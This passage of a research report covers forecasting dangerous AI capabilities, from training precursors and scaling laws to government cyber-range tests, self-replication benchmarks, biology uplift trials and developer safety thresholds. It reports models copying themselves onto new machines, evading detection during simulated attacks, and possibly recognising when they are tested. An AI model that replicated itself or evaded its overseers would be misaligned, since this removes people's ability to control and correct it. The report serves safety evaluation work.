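If the previous-token head warns of induction, an earlier signal might warn of the previous-token head and extend the lead time. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that looking for earlier signals will eventually stop working. The paper studies a network with one attention head that has to output the previous token at each position. With standard attention, networks trained on fewer than about 300 sequences attended equally to every position, and networks trained on more attended to the previous token, with no intermediate stage. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the correct pattern developed gradually as the amount of data increased.

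Lavie and colleagues conclude that the abrupt kind gives "no precursor signal", which would make the head's appearance impossible to predict by watching the network. However, they could calculate how much data the change requires. The amount is roughly proportional to L(ln L)² for sequences of length L, and their formula closely matched the experiments. A good enough theory can therefore predict a change even when monitoring gives no warning. Because their result compares networks that finished training on different amounts of data, it doesn't rule out gradual hidden progress within one run. Barak and colleagues detected such progress in networks learning parities by measuring how far the weights had moved.

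More general signals have had mixed results. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compares several measures of the structure of a network's internal activity. The best was RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the activity effectively uses. On every hard task tested, it changed before the network acquired the capability. Networks acquired easy tasks while RankMe was changing, so those tasks had no detectable precursor. The learning coefficient, which researchers in developmental interpretability had considered especially promising, showed no distinct precursor. Even a signal that precedes every hard capability may be a poor alarm, because it may also appear often when no capability follows. A result that covers only capabilities that networks acquired leaves out these false alarms.

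### Forecasting from the training settings

For induction heads, a developer can make a rough forecast before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models on ordinary web text with different batch sizes (the number of texts per training step) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text). They found that induction heads begin to form after about

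U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

steps, where B is the batch size and C the context size. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per step, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Predicted and observed times had a correlation of .986. But tokens per step ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so a forecast could be off by a factor of two without lowering the correlation much. With Pythia's settings of 1,024 texts per step and 2,048 tokens per text, the formula predicts induction after 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no induction in those models after 1.07 billion tokens, so the forecast was somewhat early.

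The formula also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't predict the differences between seeds that Howe's alarm predicted. A forecaster could use the formula to estimate when to start measuring closely, then use the alarm to refine the forecast once the run is under way.

Settings and data also determine whether induction heads form at all. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues then varied two properties of artificial text: how often an earlier token reappears, and how often a reappearing token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads never formed when the same token followed only 10% of the time, however often tokens reappeared. They did form when tokens reappeared at 10% of positions and the same token followed at least 30% of the time. Measurements like these could help a developer judge in advance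 whether a dataset favors a given circuit, but they required knowing exactly which pattern in the data the circuit relies on.

### Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

Developers often train a series of models of increasing size, so they can also try to forecast the next model's capabilities from the previous ones. This is usually difficult because small models score close to zero on hard tasks, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Most methods deal with this by measuring a weak form of the capability itself rather than its prerequisites.

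Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, simply let a model keep trying. If it succeeds once in 50,000 attempts, its estimated success rate is 0.002%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They expected success rates to follow

P = exp(−c / N^α),

where N is the number of parameters, and *c* and α are constants for each task. They fitted this to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. For one series of models, the forecast on a programming test was 5.987% and the actual score 5.990%. That was the best of four forecasts. The worst, for guessing films from emojis, was 19% too high, and the new model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one in the fit.

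Hu and colleagues proved that when a model must get every step of a composite task right and each step's success rate follows this formula, its success on the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. If the model can instead succeed by any of several routes, growth can speed up when a different route becomes the most successful. In an invented example of the first case, two necessary steps have success rates of exp(−10/N) and exp(−2/N^0.25). In an invented example of the second, the model uses the better of two routes, whose success rates are exp(−5/N^0.1) and exp(−50/N).

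| Model size N | Two necessary steps | Two alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 12% | 1.9% |
| 100, forecast from the two smaller sizes | 69% | 4% |
| 100, actual | 48% | 61% |

The forecast overestimates the danger when the steps are all necessary, but badly underestimates it when there are alternative routes to the capability. Hu and colleagues found accelerating growth on at least five of eight tasks that involved learning unusual patterns from examples. They suggest that several circuits might be responsible, but they tested this only by fitting curves, not by looking inside the models.

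Another approach is to train small models briefly on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes a capability appear in weaker models, and that this effect grows with the amount of fine-tuning data. They measured the effect for different amounts of data, then extrapolated to a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt. Using checkpoints of a three-billion-parameter model, they correctly forecast when larger models would rise above chance on four standard tests.

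Snell and colleagues could forecast the rise in performance on a broad knowledge test and a school mathematics test from models trained with about a quarter of the compute the rise required. On tests of common sense and grammar, they needed models trained with about half. They also forecast that the Llama 2 series would begin to solve difficult programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but nobody has trained such a model to check. They warn that forecasting by fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, as dangerous composite capabilities do. For a dangerous capability, fine-tuning would also require examples of the dangerous task and could produce a model that performs it.

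Splitting a test by difficulty can reveal trends that the total score hides. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice questions. As models grew, they at first got worse at hard questions, apparently because they chose tempting wrong answers. When asked where heat "doesn't flow", for example, smaller models tended to answer as if the negation weren't there. Meanwhile, performance on easy questions rose, so the total stayed flat. Wu and Lo could forecast the later jump on three tests by extending the two trends separately. But they fitted the trends to all the models below the start of the jump, which they identified by eye, and a real forecaster wouldn't know where the jump starts.

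Forecasting from proxy tasks is closer to monitoring prerequisites. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, forecast how well models would use tools, such as calling a program, after later fine-tuning. They compared scores on 42 tests across 34 existing models to find which correlated with skill at tool use. Programming, mathematics and other reasoning tests correlated most strongly. Those skills are plausible prerequisites, but early scores on these tests were too unstable to use. The forecast relied instead on six other tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, which may have nothing to do with how a model uses tools.

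The researchers trained models with six combinations of data and learning-rate schedule, and used the proxy scores to predict how they would later rank on tool use. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 15, that the forecast put in the wrong order on one tool-use test. Random guessing would get about 7.5 wrong.

| Tokens of training so far | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
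| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (end of training) | 0 | 1 |

The forecasts became accurate only near the end of pretraining, partly because the two schedules were identical until their final stage. Ranking the models by loss was much less accurate and put six or eight pairs in the wrong order at the end. Zhang and colleagues' method predicts only which model will be better, not when tool use will appear or how good it will be. It could therefore help a developer choose between training plans, but not decide when to pause a run.

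The longest-range forecasts so far come from giving small models part of the answer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reveals some of a correct solution, or lets a stronger model influence each token, so that even weak models sometimes succeed. It then fits one curve to model size and the amount of help together, and uses the curve to forecast how a large model will perform with no help. Qu's proposal to start a model partway through a correct solution is similar, but van Adrichem and colleagues used their results to make forecasts and scored them.

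One method, which uses a stronger model to help, forecast a model's score on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The actual score was 25.9%, and a curve fitted to the small models' ordinary scores was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. But the method was sensitive to chance. Its mean error for the mathematics forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when it used one run of each model size instead of averaging over several.

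The method needs tasks with known solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues have tried it only on questions that a model answers in one go. For longer tasks, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. This could be especially useful for hacking tests, where they estimate that one attempt by a frontier model costs $3,000 to $5,000. They haven't yet tried it on those tests.

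## Prerequisites of cyber, replication and biological capabilities

Howe, Snell and colleagues, and van Adrichem and colleagues all scored their forecasts on harmless skills. Nearly all the published evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from testing how finished models behave. These tests can show whether older models had the parts of a capability before newer models had the whole, but not the order in which any one model learned the parts during training.

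### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of AI models since 2023. Some of its tests are tasks that require one skill, such as working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Others are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. A range called The Last Ones simulates a small company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

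Models completed more and more of these steps before any of them completed all 32. Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who introduced the range, found that with up to 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to complete the whole attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

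Models also succeeded on single tasks before they succeeded on the full range. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and the first full success on the range came a year after that. The expert-level scores in this table come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Model | Expert-level single tasks | Average steps on the range | Whole attacks completed |
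|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | – | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | – | 2 of 10 |

(AISI's April report gives Mythos 73% on expert-level tasks, and a later one gives GPT-5.5 three completed attacks.)

The two models that completed the range also did best on the single tasks. But the tasks are parts of an attack only because they were designed to be. Nobody has shown that a model completing the range uses the skills that the tasks measure, or that a model without those skills would fail. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees growing cyber capability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. If so, many of the prerequisites are abilities that developers deliberately improve in every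 model, and a warning based on them would be triggered constantly.

### How much warning partial progress gave

The step counts in early 2026 gave good reason to expect a complete attack soon. If all 32 steps were equally hard and came in a fixed order, a model that averages 16 would already complete about a fifth of its attempts. Opus 4.6 completed none of ten, which would happen only about 9% of the time under that assumption, so the later steps were probably harder. The best single attempt in Folkerts and colleagues' tests also suggests this, because it reached 22 steps, but those steps made up less than half of the time an expert would need for the whole attack. A forecast that treated all steps as equally hard would therefore have predicted a complete attack slightly too early, which is better than predicting it too late.

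Extrapolating from the single tasks worked much less well. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

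Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the size of the error. The model, released in September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks at this level of reliability. Reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, which is 23 months at the faster rate and 39 at the slower one. Mythos, announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but even a starting point twice as high would have left about 18 months at the faster rate. AISI says the curve is not a prediction, and the Mythos result rests on only six tasks.

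Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics argued Anthropic had exaggerated the advance, partly because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber tests. That may count against Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, since it means two developers had beaten the trend instead of one.

Part of the surprise may come from how evaluators test. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on each of the single tasks used for the trend, to keep results comparable over the years. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but solved it on every attempt without it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect on seven sets of tests, two of them about hacking. Larger budgets helped substantially on several, and newer models usually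 gained more from them. A fixed low budget therefore hides more of what each new generation can do, and a prerequisite may seem to be missing when the test stopped too early.

The same finding suggests a way to get early warning without testing for prerequisites. A developer could test each model with a far larger budget than users can normally afford, assuming that a later model will achieve the same result cheaply. This resembles Hu and colleagues' method of letting a small model try a task thousands of times. Testing long attacks this way would be expensive, and nobody has measured how much lead time it gives.

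Even frequent testing of released models can miss a change. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure gave little information about how well it could handle the industrial part.

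### A network with no planted route

AISI deliberately planted a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra had 11, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so this improvement took about four months.

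Scores on single tasks changed much less. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table shows Irregular's results beside those from Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
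| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | none solved | 11 of 11 solved |

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore scored high on two of the three parts while still failing at the full attack. Because success rates multiply over a long attack, the remaining gains could turn near-certain failure into regular success. But nobody could have told from the 94% and 85% scores alone whether success at the full attack was four months or two years away. Now that the newer model scores 100%, these tests can't measure further improvement.

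Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence, choose between branches or recover from their own errors. The benchmark lays out each attack as a tree that records which steps depend on which. This is the most explicit map of prerequisites among these cyber tests, but it doesn't show whether models learn the steps in the same order.

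AISI's account of how the Astra models succeeded points to an ability missing from Irregular's list of single skills. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen in its ranges. The earlier ranges contained a planted route, so models could probably do well there without original research, which would explain why those tests didn't reveal this ability. A list of prerequisites based on known attacks is likely to omit whatever a model needs for a new kind of attack.

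AISI knew these test results best, yet it did not anticipate the success. It had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He gave no date or probability, so his expectation cannot be scored as a forecast. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year. Because the range was new, forecasters had no earlier scores on it to extrapolate from.

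The change may have been less abrupt than the results suggest. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the test largely left out breaking in from outside. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' safeguards were off. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened" targets, which suggests that the two testers used different standards.

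Irregular's scores for avoiding detection may be the most useful of the three for forecasting. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching it, so a model could succeed there with limited skill at staying hidden. On a network with active defenders, a lack of that skill could hold a model back. A clear rise from 52% would be a good reason to test models on defended networks straight away. This is a guess about one plausible prerequisite, and a model fast enough to finish before anyone reacts might not need it.

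Network defenders can get a steadier warning from the capability itself, once it appears in a closed model, which only its developer controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. When a closed model completes a cyber range, defenders therefore have some months before others can run a similar model without restrictions, although that period is getting shorter.

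### Replication

Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself onto new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), another AISI project, first divided this capability into obtaining money and computing power, getting a copy of the model's own parameters, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. It then measured each of these four areas, using 86 tasks grouped into 20 families.

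Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the five models that Black, Stickland and colleagues tested. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of them in their hardest versions. The scoring was generous, because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds in just 6.7% of single attempts would score 50%. This measure is reasonable for finding out whether an ability exists, but in a real replication attempt, a failed step might alert somebody and there might be no second try.

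The models were weakest at passing identity checks, such as those that banks and cloud companies use, and at setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 AISI reported that models could now pass simplified identity checks, and that two models had scored above 60% on its replication tests, compared with less than 5% for models from 2023. It still judged models unable to carry out several of the steps in a row undetected.

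Up to that point, replication fits the argument for early warning quite well. Researchers had named the component abilities in advance, scores were rising, and the institute could identify what was still missing. But without a date for the first full success, the lead time is unknown. Tests of separate abilities are also a poor measure of what was missing, which was sequencing the steps and avoiding notice.

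The answer also depends on how replication is defined. In December 2024, before RepliBench came out, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported that two openly available models had created running copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The experiment gave the models access to their own files and to a machine that could run them, so the models didn't have to obtain either. If that counts as replication, models had replicated before AISI published scores for the component skills, but under RepliBench's definition these models had shown only one or two of the components.

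### Biology

In biology, the feared outcome usually involves a person doing laboratory work with advice from a model, but most tests measure only the advice. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. AISI likewise reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting.

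*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) tested whether such advice helps people in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the novices with models (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five), a difference that is not statistically significant.

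The models had expert-level knowledge, but novices who could consult them did no better at the complete set of tasks. This suggests that the models supplied only some of the prerequisites. Several others could have been missing. A test question describes the problem in full, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. The novice also needs manual skill, which written answers cannot provide.

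The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that a trial of this size would reliably detect an increase only if models raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate without them. It could easily have missed a doubling. The group with models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So models may have helped modestly with individual tasks without helping more people finish.

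An alarm based on knowledge tests would have gone off by spring 2025, before the trial began. If the capability is defined as helping novices complete the whole set of tasks, this would have been a false alarm for the models in the trial. It might still prove to have been an early warning about later models in the series, with an unknown lead time. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and the trial can't show how much current ones would help a novice.

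### Lower thresholds in safety frameworks

The large developers already have a form of early warning in their safety frameworks, the published documents that link levels of capability to required precautions. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a High threshold below its Critical one. Under this framework, a model has a Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

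OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. Later that year, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out a Critical rating, and in November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. The lower threshold came at most nine months before the higher one. That is useful time for preparing safeguards, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter controls on high-risk security help. But the High threshold describes a weaker version of the same capability, so crossing it indicates progress without identifying what the model still has to learn.

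Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are similar, with a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

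Some frameworks have tried to build in the lead time. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It set the warning level low enough that a model just below it should remain safe even with six times the effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework pairs its critical capability levels with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds are set below those levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber level, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the level itself.

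These margins work only if capability grows fairly steadily. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents of new models, agreed in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biological threshold, but doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. The cyber results give some support to this doubt. AISI underestimated the rate of progress twice within half a year, and a model completed its hardest cyber range the first time AISI used it.

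OpenAI flagged the possible Critical rating before it released GPT-6 Astra. A warning only has to come before the public gets the model to inform a release decision, so a direct test of the finished model can provide it. The case is harder if a model becomes dangerous while its developer is still training it or using it internally, because then only a warning that comes before the capability would help.

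### Testing behaviour and tracking circuits

All of these thresholds rely mainly on how models behave in tests. No developer appears to have reported tracking circuits during training to anticipate a cyber, replication or biological capability. The nearest published work is probably Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which compared the model's internal features at different points in its later training. Features related to fake or suspicious content grew stronger, and the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests when researchers suppressed such features. A developer can therefore follow internal changes in a commercial model. But these features may reflect the model's ability to recognise a test, which is not one of the capabilities in these frameworks, and Anthropic used the comparison to understand changes that had already happened.

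Howe's alarm for induction needed a known mechanism, closely spaced checkpoints, and blocked runs to reveal false alarms. A developer can save more checkpoints, but nobody has identified the circuits a model uses to find a new flaw in a program. The model probably also uses many of these circuits for ordinary programming, just as a previous-token head is useful without induction, so an alarm based on them could go off in any model that writes good code. To measure how often that happens, a developer would need blocked runs in which a model learns to program well but never learns to hack. Removing security material from the training data might not be enough to keep a model from learning to hack, because a good programmer can work out a lot about how programs fail.
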